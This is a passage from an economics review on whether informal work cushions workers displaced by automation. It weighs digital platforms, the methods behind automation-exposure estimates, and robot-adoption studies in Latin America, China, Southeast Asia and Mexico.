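A platform's commission lowers the pay from informal work but still leaves that work open to people who lose formal jobs. It takes the same percentage however many people work informally, so it does not make earnings fall faster as more people join. In the model, workers would respond to the lower pay by moving to formal jobs, but people who have just lost those jobs may be unable to do so and would have to accept it.

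Entry control, by contrast, limits L directly. If the platform admits no more drivers, a displaced worker cannot get in by accepting less money. She can still work outside the platform, but p is lower there if most customers have moved to the app. Informal work is least able to absorb displaced workers when a company both limits entry and has most of the customers.

How likely this is depends on competition. Fietz and Lay (2023), in *Digitalisation and Labour Markets in Developing Countries*, point out that network effects can concentrate a market in a few companies. Passengers prefer the app with the most drivers, and drivers prefer the one with the most passengers, so the largest company tends to grow. With few rivals, it can raise its commission. Drivers and passengers can limit such increases through platform bypass, where they meet through the app and then arrange later trips directly.

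### The reply: shorter searches, records and credit

Other writers think platforms make informal work a better refuge. A street vendor or driver spends many unpaid hours looking for customers, and strangers have little reason to trust him. The World Economic Forum's *How AI is reshaping the future of informal work in the Global South* (2025) argues that AI tools can help these workers find jobs, overcome language barriers and build a reputation that others can verify. In the equation above, better matching raises A, and greater trust may raise p.

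Records of work can also help workers get credit. Anthony Tan, who co-founded Grab and has a commercial interest in this argument, reports in *AI and the Informal Economy* (2026) that Grab lent $3.2 billion to drivers and merchants in 2025, and that 68% of the borrowers had never had formal credit before. Grab judges borrowers by their earnings on the platform and deducts repayments in proportion to their daily income. Half of the drivers who borrowed said they did so to avoid unlicensed lenders.

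This credit may come too late for a displaced worker, because Grab's lending relies on earnings records and a newcomer has none when she needs her first motorbike. Some of the old strongmen's groups in Jakarta gave interest-free loans for a down payment at that point. Platform credit is more useful to people already working on the platform, though it may also make it harder for them to leave.

Tan also reports that drivers' average earnings per online hour rose by 5.5% in 2025. This figure covers only Grab's drivers, with no comparison to drivers outside the app. If less productive drivers leave, the average can rise even when nobody who stays earns more. Fietz and Lay call the wider evidence on how platforms affect labour markets patchy.

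The two sides also disagree about whether platforms bring informal workers closer to formal status. The World Bank's *Digital platforms* says platforms can help organise occupations that would otherwise be informal, but warns that workers may face arbitrary disconnection and opaque pay. Platform companies also hold data that governments could use to register and insure workers. Malaysia's Gig Workers Act of March 2026 extends social security to gig workers without making them employees, an approach Tan supports.

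Mallett found little progress of this kind in Kampala. Uber spent an average of $150 per rider on licences and related costs, but SafeBoda, the most successful local platform, did not require the official licence. All three leading companies treated riders as independent contractors, and app riders gained no new labour protections. The companies were also reluctant to share data with the government.

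Older forms of mutual support can survive the move to platforms. MIT GOV/LAB's *Streets Ahead* reports that Jakarta's app drivers still organise in traditional ways, and Nowak found that drivers had formed their own mutual aid groups. These groups can help a driver after an accident, but they do not set the fare or commission.

### Where the two views make different predictions

Some outcomes fit both views. If platforms take over informal work but keep admitting people, unemployment will stay low and surveys will still count most app drivers as informal. The table lists outcomes that would help tell the views apart.

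| Question | If informal work remains an open buffer | If platforms take it over or shrink it |
|---|---|---|
| Can people who lose formal jobs still enter informal work? | Yes, about as easily where platforms are common | Less easily, once companies limit entry |
| How much does unemployment rise after formal layoffs? | Little, with or without platforms | More where platforms dominate, if informal work has shrunk |
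| What share of the customer's payment does the worker keep? | A steady share, because workers can leave | A falling share as other ways of finding customers disappear |
| What happens to workers outside the platform? | They keep most of their customers, because platforms bring new demand | They lose customers and must join, accept less or leave |
| How many workers does a given amount of business need? | About as many as before, or demand grows enough to make up for any saving | Fewer, as software replaces middlemen and later perhaps the service itself |

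A platform's effect on informal work may also change as it grows. A new company needs workers, so it charges them little and admits almost anyone, as Gojek did at the stands and several platforms did in Kampala. Evidence from those years will tend to favour the buffer view. Commissions and entry rules would test that view more strictly in cities where one or two companies already have most of the customers.

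## What estimates of automation risk measure and whom they leave out

Both views begin with automation displacing formal workers, but estimates of how many it could displace vary widely. In 2016 the ILO estimated that 56% of jobs in five Southeast Asian countries were at high risk of automation. The World Bank (2026) estimates that only 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are at risk of automation by generative AI, which produces text, images and code.

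Estimates of automation risk measure exposure, the share of a job's tasks or of a country's jobs that a technology could affect, and are not forecasts of job losses. They can also miss much of informal work because the task lists usually come from rich countries and many surveys and records cover only formal jobs. Most scores don't account for low wages or slow adoption, and exposure estimates don't cover what jobs displaced workers take next.

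### How researchers build an estimate

Most researchers start with O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation, and score how well a technology could do each task. For one widely used measure, described by the World Bank, Eloundou and colleagues had people and an AI model judge whether a large language model could do a task as well as a person in less than half the time.

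AI models now do much of this scoring. In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), each prompt contains the scoring rules, an occupation's description and one of its tasks. Some versions add answers from O*NET's worker surveys, such as how often the job requires face-to-face discussion, with a warning that these answers describe the whole occupation rather than the task.

Researchers then combine the task scores for each occupation and weight the occupations by how many people work in them:

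*national exposure* = sum of (*occupation's share of workers* × *occupation's exposure*)

The same arithmetic works for formal and informal jobs. Suppose 30% of workers hold formal jobs, half of which are exposed to automation, and 70% hold informal jobs, a tenth of which are exposed. The share of all jobs exposed is then 0.30 × 50% + 0.70 × 10%, or 22%.

*The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) combines occupation scores with ILO employment data for 141 countries. When an occupation has the same score everywhere, countries' estimates differ only because their mix of occupations differs. The employment data have only 40 occupational categories, which is coarse for informal work. At that level of detail, the ILO's classification groups market stallholders with cashiers and contact-centre salespeople as "sales workers".

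The result also depends on how much of a job AI must affect before the job counts as exposed. Azuara and co-authors, cited by Montes-Rojas and colleagues, estimate that about three-quarters of jobs in Chile, Mexico and Peru are exposed if the threshold is 10% of tasks, but only 6% to 20% if it is 40%.

Exposure may be good for a worker if the technology makes her more productive instead of replacing her. The ILO and Poland's National Research Institute try to separate the two cases with an index based on the average score of an occupation's tasks and how much the scores vary. Software could do most of the job if nearly all the tasks score high. If the scores vary widely, some tasks still need a person, and AI is more likely to help with the rest.

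The World Bank compared six versions of the common AI exposure measures and found correlations from 0.55 to 0.91. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because most of the measures rely on similar task lists and could share mistakes.

### What the current estimates say

Jobs in high-income countries are about three times as likely to be at risk from generative AI as jobs in poorer countries, according to the World Bank. The two groups of countries differ much less in the share of jobs that AI could make more productive.

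*Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a joint ILO–World Bank study, uses a broader measure that includes both kinds of exposure. The IMF uses an even broader one, and its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, presented the latest figures in October 2026 (allAfrica, 2026).

| Source | What it counts | Poorer countries | Richer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank | Jobs at risk of automation by generative AI | 4.5% (low- and middle-income) | 14.2% (high-income) |
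| World Bank | Jobs that AI could make meaningfully more productive | 16.2% (low- and middle-income) | 18.7% (high-income) |
| Gmyrek and colleagues | Jobs exposed to generative AI in either way | About 15% (low-income) | About 32% (high-income) |
| IMF, reported by allAfrica | Jobs that AI could affect | 23% (low-income) | About 60% (advanced economies) |

The first row is the most relevant to informal employment as a buffer, because it comes closest to counting jobs that people might lose. A 2024 ILO–World Bank study estimated that 26% to 38% of jobs in Latin America had some exposure, including 2% to 5% at serious risk of automation. Formal workers were more exposed than informal workers, as in other studies of the region.

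The jobs at risk are few but often among the better ones. In poorer countries, many are formal service jobs, including entry-level clerical posts, and women and young people hold a disproportionate share of them, according to Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs* (2026).

### Task lists borrowed from rich countries

The ILO's 56% figure covered Cambodia, Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. The ILO study, *ASEAN in Transformation*, gives it as a share of all employment. UN News' *As robotics advance in South-East Asia, investment needed to build skilled workforce* (2016) instead described it as a share of "all salaried employment", which would exclude the region's many self-employed farmers and traders.

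Press figures support this. Daily Sabah's *Millions of SE Asian jobs may be lost to automation* (2016) also refers to the salaried workforce, but puts the number of workers at risk at 137 million. If that is 56% of the total, the total is about 245 million, which is roughly the number of people working in the five countries at the time and far more than the number in salaried jobs.

The estimate therefore did count informal workers. However, it used automation probabilities adapted from those Carl Frey and Michael Osborne calculated for US occupations, so a Cambodian tailor's estimated risk depended largely on what tailors do in the United States. The 56% figure also covered all kinds of automation over the next couple of decades, while the World Bank's 4.5% covers only generative AI, across a much larger group of countries, so the gap between them doesn't mean that the danger has shrunk.

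Researchers still face the problem that task descriptions borrowed from one country may not fit jobs in another. *The Privilege of Exposure* (2026), a study of Indian graduates, attaches three exposure indices to India's 130 occupation groups and warns that the same occupation code may cover different tasks in India than in the United States. A shop's bookkeeper in Chicago might spend the day in accounting software, while one in a small Indian town might write up a ledger, collect debts and serve customers.

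Skills surveys are one remedy, because they ask workers what they actually do. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a method that matches O*NET's tasks to the skills listed in these surveys. Gmyrek and colleagues used surveys from 46 countries to compare people in the same occupations, and found that workers in developing countries did substantially fewer non-routine analytical tasks, the kind that generative AI is best at, even in occupations the index rates as highly exposed. Standard measures therefore overestimate the effect of generative AI in poorer countries.

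The index that Gmyrek and colleagues used avoids US data, but its nearly 30,000 tasks come from Poland's official list of occupations. Like the United States, Poland is a high-income country with far less informal work than India or Kenya.

In the 22% example, suppose a borrowed task list raises the estimated share of informal jobs that are exposed from 10% to 30%. Estimated national exposure then rises to 36%, although nobody's work has changed. Because most workers are informal, an error about their tasks changes the total more than an equally large error about formal jobs.

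### A measure that varies by country

Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, tried to solve the problem by scoring each task separately for each country. They had an AI model judge 18,797 O*NET tasks in each of 124 economies, about 2.3 million combinations in all. A task counted as exposed in a country if current technology could take over a meaningful share of it there, reliably and at a reasonable cost.

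In low-income economies, 43.2% of the task-country combinations were exposed under US conditions but not under local ones, compared with 6.7% in high-income economies. For example, software can do much of the work of checking a land title where the registry is complete and the rules are formal, but not where the job depends on a broker who knows the local office.

The share of exposed tasks ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. These are shares of a fixed list of tasks, not of jobs. The list isn't weighted by how many South Sudanese do each task, so the country's figure doesn't mean that 3.3% of its workers are at risk.

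The model also classified each exposed task by whether technology would mainly replace workers, mainly help them, or could do either depending on how firms organised the work. Countries with more informal employment had fewer exposed tasks, but the model classified a larger share of those tasks as ones where technology would mainly replace workers.

Overall replacement also depends on how many tasks are exposed. If 10% of tasks are exposed in one country and workers would mainly be replaced in 45% of those, replacement accounts for 4.5% of all tasks. If 50% are exposed in another country and workers would mainly be replaced in 30% of those, it accounts for 15%.

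Informality itself may not explain the pattern either. When Garg and colleagues adjusted for GDP per capita, the relationship reversed, with replacement making up a smaller share of exposed tasks in more informal countries. The original pattern probably arises because highly informal countries tend to be poor. In low-income countries, ordinary rule-based software could do more than half of the exposed tasks, such as applying payroll rules, compared with about a quarter in high-income countries.

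AI plays a material part in only about 35% of exposed tasks in the poorest countries, compared with more than 70% in the richest. Estimates that cover only generative AI, including the 4.5% figure, therefore leave out much of the automation feasible in poor countries. For example, a small lender that replaces two clerks with a basic accounting program has automated their work without AI.

Garg and colleagues checked their scores against real technology use. Using a World Bank survey of firms, they found that in 11 of 12 countries the scores predicted firms' level of technology better than fixed industry scores did. The scores also tracked the use of industrial robots and chatbots. These checks provide little evidence about street vendors or home-based workers, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that O*NET misses differences in tasks, "especially in informal or locally organised work".

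### Data that cover only formal jobs

Even with perfect task scores, researchers need data on workers, and the most detailed data often cover only registered workers. *U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics* (2021) used Colombia's social security records to study whether Colombians lost jobs because of robots in the United States. Colombia had only 124 industrial robots in 2016, but American robots could make goods that US buyers used to import. Group Phoenix, a packaging company, had moved production and 145 jobs from Colombia to Virginia.

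The economists followed about 9.5 million workers between 2011 and 2016. They measured each industry's exposure to robots in each local labour market by multiplying the industry's number of robots per thousand workers in the US by its share of local employment in 2008. For example, if plastics plants employ 10% of a town's registered workers, and the US plastics industry has 12 robots per thousand workers, exposure is 1.2.

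Workers in more exposed industries did worse. If exposure rose from 0.5 to 1.4, roughly the gap between one of the least exposed towns and one of the most exposed, a worker would be 0.2% less likely to have a formal job and 0.8% more likely to be dismissed, and wages would be 1.86% lower. The effects were larger in places that had exported more to the United States, which fits the idea that production had moved back there. Women, older workers and employees of small and medium-sized firms fared worst.

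However, the economists found no significant effect on formal workers across local labour markets as a whole. They suggest that the affected industries employ few people and that other industries may have gained from cheaper US inputs.

Contribution records can't show what happened to people who left formal work. A worker who stops paying contributions may be unemployed, working informally or no longer looking for a job. If 100 dismissed workers disappeared from the records, the data would be the same whether they were all selling food on the street, and so absorbed by informal work, or all looking for a job.

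The wage estimate also misses income losses among informal workers, because it uses earnings reported to social security. If a dismissed machinist now makes half as much from a fruit stall, the estimate does not include her loss or any fall in the earnings of existing fruit sellers.

The exposure measure leaves out informal workers too, because each industry's share of local employment also comes from social security records. Suppose a town has 1,000 registered and 1,000 informal workers, and a plastics plant employs 100 of the registered ones. The plant counts as 10% of local employment, although it employs only 5% of the town's workers.

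The economists chose these records because they follow the same people from year to year. Colombia's household surveys include informal workers but use a different sample each time. Studies of robots in other countries have used household surveys to observe informal jobs directly.

Surveys of firms miss informal work too. About 20% of firms in six developing countries had recently used an AI chatbot, compared with 34% in the United States, according to the World Bank, but the survey covered only formal firms with at least five workers. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half are self-employed.

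Online job advertisements are another popular source. A study of 84 economies, summarised by the World Bank, found that advertisements for jobs that AI could easily replace fell sharply in high-income countries after the release of ChatGPT. In poorer countries the drop was small and not statistically significant. This is useful evidence about formal hiring, but someone who needs help on a market stall is more likely to ask a relative than to post an advertisement.

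In the 22% example, a researcher with data only on formal jobs would report an exposure of 50%. That figure would be right for formal workers but more than twice the true figure for the whole economy.

### Low wages and slow adoption

A technology that can do a task may still not replace the workers who do it. Egana-delSol and Vargas-Faulbaum (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, point out that adoption also depends on wages, the cost of capital and whether workers have the skills to use the technology. Software that saves money where clerks earn $20 an hour may cost more than it saves where they earn $1.

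Most exposure scores don't account for this, and actual use differs far more between rich and poor countries than exposure does. According to the World Bank, an internet user in a high-income country is 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, while exposure is only about three times as high.

Ng'weno and Dahouei (2025) argue in *AI and Semi-Formal Work* that, in the short to medium term, AI will have little effect on jobs or productivity in informal work such as smallholder farming and small-scale retail, because such work uses so little capital and technology. They expect any gains to come mostly through what they call semi-formal workers, such as delivery couriers, mobile-money agents and community health workers, who have smartphones and serve formal organisations. They see the greatest risk of replacement in formal office work.

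If they are right, a displaced office worker could still turn to informal trade, because AI would not have replaced that work too. But they also say platform drivers and couriers are likely to adopt AI quickly, so informal work organised through platforms may change much sooner than the rest.

According to allAfrica, Georgieva said that poor countries are less exposed to AI because they are adopting it more slowly, not because they are better protected from it. On this view, informal workers have more time before AI affects them, but no lasting protection.

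Her explanation doesn't fit most published estimates very well. If an occupation has the same score in every country, slow adoption cannot lower a country's exposure. The figure is low because more people farm, trade and do manual work, and fewer work in offices. The IMF's own economists similarly suggested in 2024 that emerging markets may be partly shielded because their jobs involve fewer cognitive tasks.

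The Atlas supports her more strongly, because its scores reflect local conditions. Many of the tasks in the 43.2% could become exposed as firms acquire machinery, digital records and reliable connections. The number of workers this would affect is unclear, because the figure counts tasks on a US list, and a poor country may have very few people doing some of them.

Both arguments are therefore partly right, but they apply to different workers. A woman selling vegetables is less exposed mainly because of the work she does, and faster adoption of chatbots won't change that. A records clerk in a government office may be safe only until the office digitises its files.

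Slow adoption may also delay the benefits of AI more than the losses. Gmyrek and colleagues found that workers in jobs at risk of automation usually have internet access, even in low-income countries, but many of the workers whom AI could help do not. For example, an insurance clerk in Dakar may have to compete with software long before a nurse in a rural clinic can use AI.

Evidence from earlier automation also gives reason to doubt that informal workers are safe. Egana-delSol and Vargas-Faulbaum cite research on Chile after the pandemic which found that automation affected informal employees three times as much as formal ones. That research covers employees, not people who run their own stalls. Some informal employees work off the books in registered firms, where they may do the same routine tasks as their formal colleagues and be cheaper to dismiss.

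### Where the displaced workers go

Even an accurate exposure figure covers only the jobs that a technology could affect directly. In the 22% example, nine in ten informal jobs are unexposed, and the people in them make up 63% of all workers. These informal workers can still lose income when formal workers lose their jobs.

Suppose 30% of workers hold formal jobs, half of those jobs are exposed to automation, and firms automate a fifth of the exposed jobs. This would displace 3% of all workers. If they all moved into informal work, the informal share would rise from 70% to 73%, and 4.3% more people would be competing for informal customers.

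In the buffer model's rough calculation of crowding, informal earnings fall by about 4.2% under the main settings if households buy as many formal goods as before. As in the earlier example, most of what the newcomers earn comes out of the pay of people who already worked informally.

Automation has then displaced 3% of workers from formal jobs and reduced the earnings of another 70%, most of whom do work that no machine can do. A figure of 22% does not measure these effects, and it would be the same if the displaced workers stayed unemployed instead of competing for informal customers.

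The actual loss could be smaller if demand for informal goods grows, as it does in the model's main simulation. But if displaced workers crowd into a few trades, such as street vending, earnings there could fall much further.

Exposure estimates also count only jobs that already exist. Ng'weno and Dahouei expect the losses at banks, call centres and similar employers in emerging markets to be mostly new jobs that are never created, rather than dismissals of current staff. Gmyrek and colleagues raise a similar concern about a "white-collar bypass", in which poorer countries may never develop the clerical jobs that helped many people, especially women, into good employment in rich countries.

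Such jobs can matter more than their number suggests. In Kenya, information technology, finance and professional services contributed 2% of jobs between 2006 and 2019 but 19% of economic growth, according to the World Bank. If a Nairobi bank stops hiring junior clerks, its staff records show no dismissals. But the school leavers who would have filled those posts still need an income, and some will look for it in the same informal trades as displaced workers.

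## Where workers went when firms adopted robots

Social security records do not cover people who leave formal work, so the Colombian study of US robots could not show where they went. Household surveys include these people because interviewers ask about all work, registered or not. Economists have used these surveys to find out where workers went after firms in Latin America, China and Southeast Asia installed industrial robots, programmable machines that weld, paint, pack and move goods.

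Robots are a small part of automation, and most are used in car, electronics, metal and plastics plants. But they are easier to study than software because the International Federation of Robotics surveys robot makers every year and counts shipments by country and industry.

### Robots in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico

Brambilla and colleagues studied 91 urban districts in Latin America's three largest economies from 2004 to 2016. Over that period, the number of robots rose from 2,500 to about 20,000 in Mexico, from 200 to over 10,000 in Brazil, and from almost none to 2,000 in Argentina.

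They had no count of the robots in each district, so they estimated its exposure from its mix of industries and the number of robots per thousand workers in each industry nationwide. The Colombian study used a similar method, but with robot figures from the United States. A district of farms and shops has an estimated exposure close to zero.

Firms tend to buy robots when business is good, so a local boom may bring both robots and formal jobs and hide any displacement. To correct for this, Brambilla and colleagues used the spread of robots in 22 European countries to predict exposure in Latin America. If European car makers adopt robots quickly, it is probably because robots for making cars have become better or cheaper, which has little to do with the economy of a particular Mexican state. With the European figures, the estimated loss of formal jobs was about two-thirds larger, which suggests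 that booms had hidden some of it.

The table shows the effect of an extra 0.027 robots per thousand workers, the average annual increase in the period.

| Outcome in the district | Estimated effect | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | +0.10 points | Yes |
| Informality rate among employees | +0.23 points | Yes |
| Number of formal employees | −0.7% | Yes, but not under a stricter test |
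| Number of informal employees | +0.4% | No |
| Number of self-employed workers | +0.5% | No |

The stricter test accounts for districts with similar industries having good and bad years together, which means that the 91 districts contain less independent information than 91 unrelated ones would. The results for unemployment and informality passed this test, but the loss of formal jobs, which is the starting point of the whole argument, did not.

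The effects also look too large to come from robots alone. By these estimates, one extra robot per thousand workers would raise the unemployment rate by 3.8 points, or roughly 40 more unemployed people for every robot. Brambilla and colleagues suggest that their measure also picks up other changes firms made at the same time, such as new software and outsourcing. The results probably describe automation in robot-using industries more generally.

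The car industry accounts for about 86% of the statistical weight in the estimates, so anything else that hurt car-making towns in these years could look like an effect of robots. When the economists left out the six districts that depend most on car making, unemployment and informality still rose with exposure to robots, though the estimate for informality became less precise.

### Did informal work absorb the displaced?

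Brambilla and colleagues conclude that informal work acts as a buffer and prevents a larger rise in unemployment. The rise in the informality rate is weak evidence for this, because the rate can rise when formal jobs disappear, even if none of the displaced workers move into informal work.

In a district with 60 formal and 40 informal employees, the informality rate is 40%. If five formal workers lose their jobs and stay unemployed, 40 of the remaining 95 employees are informal, so the rate rises to 42.1% even though nobody has moved into informal work. If all five found informal jobs instead, the rate would rise to 45%.

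The same arithmetic accounts for much of the Latin American result. In a district with this 60:40 split, losing 0.7% of formal jobs would by itself raise the informality rate by about 0.17 percentage points, nearly three-quarters of the 0.23 points in the table. New informal jobs are needed to explain only the remainder.

The number of informal jobs is a better test, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether informal work acted as a buffer. It is compatible with changes from a fall of 0.2% to a rise of 0.9%, and Brambilla and colleagues call it only "not incompatible" with a buffer.

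The paper's appendix has more useful figures, which express each kind of job as a share of the working-age population. This population doesn't shrink when people lose their jobs, so a loss of formal jobs can't by itself raise the informal share. For the same increase in robots, the share of people in formal jobs falls by 0.15 percentage points, the share in informal employee jobs rises by 0.16 points, and total employment hardly changes. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that informal work absorbed nearly everyone who lost a formal job. But the rise in informal jobs narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the estimates are also consistent with a drop in total employment as large as the entire fall in formal jobs.

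If employment barely changed, the extra unemployment must have come mainly from people who had not been looking for work before. The estimated share of people outside the labour force falls slightly, but again the change is not statistically significant. Relatives of displaced workers may have started looking for jobs to make up for lost income.

The evidence that self-employment absorbed workers is firmer, at least in smaller places. The main estimates give populous districts more weight. When Brambilla and colleagues weighted every district equally, they found a statistically significant increase of about 0.8% in the number of self-employed workers. They also found a significant increase when they predicted exposure from five European countries instead of 22, so the result depends a good deal on the choice of method.

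Informality can also rise because employers change the terms of a job. A factory that buys robots might keep some of its packers but stop paying their pension contributions. These packers would raise the informality rate without losing their jobs, and district averages can't distinguish them from displaced workers who found informal jobs elsewhere.

Even a precisely estimated rise in informal jobs would not show how much higher unemployment would have been without them. To estimate that, economists would need to compare districts that are equally exposed to robots but differ in how easily workers can enter informal work. Economists have tried similar comparisons in some studies of trade shocks.

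### Smaller gains in exposed districts

All these estimates compare districts more exposed to robots with districts less exposed, so they do not show whether conditions improved or worsened overall.

If informality falls from 45% to 35% in a district without robots and from 45% to 37% in a district with many, the method attributes a rise of two points to robots, even though informality fell by eight points in the exposed district. Informality did fall in much of the region. Between the first and last surveys, the average rate fell from 47.3% to 32.8% in Argentina and from 30.6% to 19.2% in Brazil, though it rose from 53.7% to 59.1% in Mexico. Brambilla and colleagues therefore describe exposed districts as having made smaller gains.

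The comparison also leaves out any effect of robots that all districts share. Suppose robots raise formal employment by 1% nationwide through cheaper cars and higher exports, but also remove 1.5% of formal jobs in car-making districts. The estimate would be a loss of 1.5%, when the true change is a loss of 0.5% in those districts and a gain of 1% elsewhere. The method can also understate job losses, for instance if plants with robots take customers from plants in other districts. Adding up the district estimates would therefore give the wrong national figure.

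### Who became unemployed and who became informal

The effects differed sharply by schooling. Robots raised unemployment among people who had not finished secondary school. Among those who had finished but had no degree, robots reduced formal employment and raised informality. Unemployment did not rise among university graduates, who seldom do the manual work that robots take over.

The workers who became unemployed were those with the least schooling, who are usually the poorest. This fits poorly with the buffer view that poor people take informal work because they can't afford to be unemployed.

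Brambilla and colleagues explain the difference by how common informal work already was. About 48% of employees in the least-schooled group were informal, compared with 28% in the middle group, so the rate had less room to rise among the least schooled. That may explain why informality rose less in that group, but not why those who lost jobs failed to find informal ones. Perhaps better-schooled workers who had lost formal jobs took informal jobs that people with less schooling would otherwise have filled.

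The effects on unemployment and informality were largest for people aged 18 to 35 and close to zero for those over 50, whom firms find more expensive to replace. Brambilla and colleagues have no data on digital platforms, but they conjecture that platforms may have made it easier for young people to take up flexible work, probably at lower pay.

### Following the same workers in China

Unlike district averages, surveys that revisit the same households every few years can show whether the people who lost formal jobs were the ones who took informal jobs.

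Lin's *Robots and Informal Employment in China* uses survey data from 2010 to 2018. One more robot per thousand workers raised the informal share of employment by 1.16 percentage points, or nearly 12 informal workers per robot. The increase came from people who had held formal jobs at the start, not from people entering or returning to the labour force. The former formal workers tended to move into informal jobs outside manufacturing or with less routine work.

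This is much better evidence of absorption than the Latin American study offers, because the workers themselves moved from formal to informal jobs. The effect size is also easier to believe. Brambilla and colleagues' estimate implies a rise of 8.7 points per robot per thousand workers, more than seven times as much, although the two studies may define informality differently.

Lin also found that wives were more likely to enter the labour force and take informal jobs if their husbands worked informally rather than formally, and that daughters were more likely to do so if their mothers worked informally. A displaced worker who takes informal work may therefore bring a relative into it too, which would add to the crowding that lowers informal earnings.

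Other studies of China mostly agree:

- Zhu, Li and Fu (2024) find that robots pushed people from formal jobs in industry into informal jobs in services, especially in smaller cities and among the low-skilled. Robots had no effect on moves in the opposite direction.
- Chen, Zhao and Zhao (2022), in *Robots and Informal Employment*, find no change in total employment but a higher chance of working informally. Workers with little education became less likely to hold formal jobs in large firms and more likely to start businesses simply to survive.
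- Linghu (2025), in *The impact of robots on informal employment*, finds more informal employment and no significant effect on unemployment or on the number of people in the labour force.

The survival businesses in the study by Chen and colleagues resemble the largest group of informal firms in Brazil, which exist because their owners need an income. People with more education became less likely to start a business to pursue an opportunity. Robots therefore seem to have changed the mix of new businesses as well as the number of informal workers, with more people starting the kind least likely to grow.

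The agreement among these three studies is weaker evidence than it appears because they all use the same survey, the China Family Panel Studies. *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2024), which also followed Chinese households over time, contradicts them. When robot exposure rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much it varies, labour force participation fell by 1%, employment by 7% and hourly earnings by 8%. Employment would not have fallen if informal work had absorbed everyone.

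Both sets of results can be partly right. Finding no significant effect on unemployment does not prove there was none, and the people who left the labour force in the study by Giuntella and colleagues would not count as unemployed anyway. On balance, the Chinese evidence shows that many displaced workers moved into informal jobs, but not that nearly all of them did.

### More formal jobs in Southeast Asia, but for other people

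In Southeast Asia, robots seem to have created more formal jobs than they removed. *Future Jobs*, a World Bank book (Arias, Fukuzawa and colleagues, 2025), estimates that robots displaced 1.4 million low-skilled formal workers, or 3.3% of that group, in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Viet Nam between 2018 and 2022. Over the same period, robots helped create about 2 million skilled formal jobs, or 4.3% of skilled formal employment.

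These are estimates, not counts of actual dismissals. The economists compared provinces and districts much as Brambilla and colleagues did, but predicted exposure from robot adoption in 54 countries. Employment and average wages grew faster where exposure was higher, mainly because workers with tertiary education gained. Hourly wages fell among people with primary schooling or less. Multiplying effects like these by the growth in robots and the size of each group gives a number of jobs, such as 1.67 million new jobs for everyone with tertiary education in the five countries.

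The book gives more detail for Viet Nam, where the labour force survey covers individual districts:

| Viet Nam, 2018–2022 | Central estimate | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled formal workers displaced | 66,800 | 14,900 to 118,800 |
| Formal jobs created for workers with tertiary education | 254,700 | 38,500 to 471,000 |

The two ranges overlap, so the data do not firmly establish that robots created more formal jobs than they removed in Viet Nam. The new jobs would not have helped most displaced workers anyway, because an assembly worker who left school at 12 can't take a job that requires a degree.

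Arias and colleagues think displaced workers probably moved into informal work. In Vietnamese districts with more robots, informality rose only among low-skilled workers. Robots reduced low-skilled wage employment in routine manual jobs, but the total employment of less-educated people did not change significantly. If wage jobs disappear and about as many people are still working, some must have found other work. Together, these employment results are stronger evidence of a move into informal work than a rising informality rate alone.

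The evidence is still incomplete because the survey data track districts rather than individual workers. The estimate of lost formal jobs also counts every wage worker as formal, while the informality rate depends on whether a worker has an employment pension. A labourer whose factory never registered him would therefore count as a displaced formal worker if he lost his job.

Foreign investment also makes it hard to isolate the effect of robots on jobs. Robots spread quickly in Viet Nam after 2016, mostly in industrial zones with many foreign-owned electronics and electrical factories, while new trade agreements and the trade dispute between China and the United States were bringing more production to the country. A new phone factory brings both robots and jobs, and some of those jobs would have come without the robots. Predicting exposure to robots from adoption in other countries does not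 fully solve this problem, because electronics makers were expanding and automating worldwide.

The informality results are for Viet Nam alone. A World Bank press release, *New technologies have boosted employment in East Asia and Pacific* (2025), nevertheless reports that lower-skilled and older workers across the region were pushed into informal employment. That may well be true in Thailand or Indonesia, but the Vietnamese estimates can't show it.

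Older workers gained less than younger ones from robots in Viet Nam, whereas in Latin America people over 50 were the least affected. Arias and colleagues suggest that older workers in East Asia have less education and do more routine manual work. In Latin America, long service seems to have protected older workers.

### Mexico without formal job losses

Serrano (2024), in *Essays in Labor Economics*, found no loss of formal jobs in Mexico, one of the three countries that Brambilla and colleagues studied. He used customs records, which show the municipality and month of firms' robot imports. Mexico makes very few robots, so these records cover nearly all the robots that firms there buy.

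Serrano divided the country into 1,806 commuting zones, areas within which people travel to work, and noted when each zone first imported robots. He then compared zones that had started importing with zones that would start later. He left out zones that never bought robots because they are mostly unlike those that did.

Over the first four years, formal employment was on average 1.6% higher than in the comparison zones, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimates rule out an average fall of more than 0.7%. Average formal wages did not fall, and output per worker rose. The workers most likely to suffer, such as those in manufacturing and in occupations related to robots, had at most small losses.

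For comparison, average exposure in Mexico reached 0.28 robots per thousand workers in 2016. Brambilla and colleagues estimate that a district with that exposure would have about 7% fewer formal employees than one with no robots. The two measures are not identical, but a gap this wide is hard to reconcile.

Serrano's main difficulty is that growing areas may buy robots first, which would make robots look better for jobs than they are. He dealt with this in two further ways. Within each zone, he compared manufacturing industries that use many robots with industries outside manufacturing that use none, so that zone-wide growth would cancel out. He also compared each zone with a weighted mix of other zones whose employment had followed the same path before the robots arrived. Neither method showed a loss of formal jobs.

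If firms displaced few formal workers, informal work had few people to absorb. Serrano's results suggest that in Mexico, at least in the short run, the buffer may hardly have been needed, but they do not contradict the buffer view.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how economists measure robots. Suppose two towns each have a car plant with 1,000 workers, and one plant buys 100 robots while the other buys none. A method based on industry averages assigns 50 robots to each town, whereas customs records show which town has them. Brambilla and colleagues also had too few districts to estimate effects for each country separately, so their average could reflect losses in Argentina and Brazil even if Mexico had none.

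Whether the productivity effect outweighs displacement also depends on what firms sell. Suppose a plant makes 1,000 units with 100 workers. Robots cut the labour needed per unit by 20% and allow the plant to lower its price by 10%. The number of workers it then needs depends on how much the lower price increases sales.
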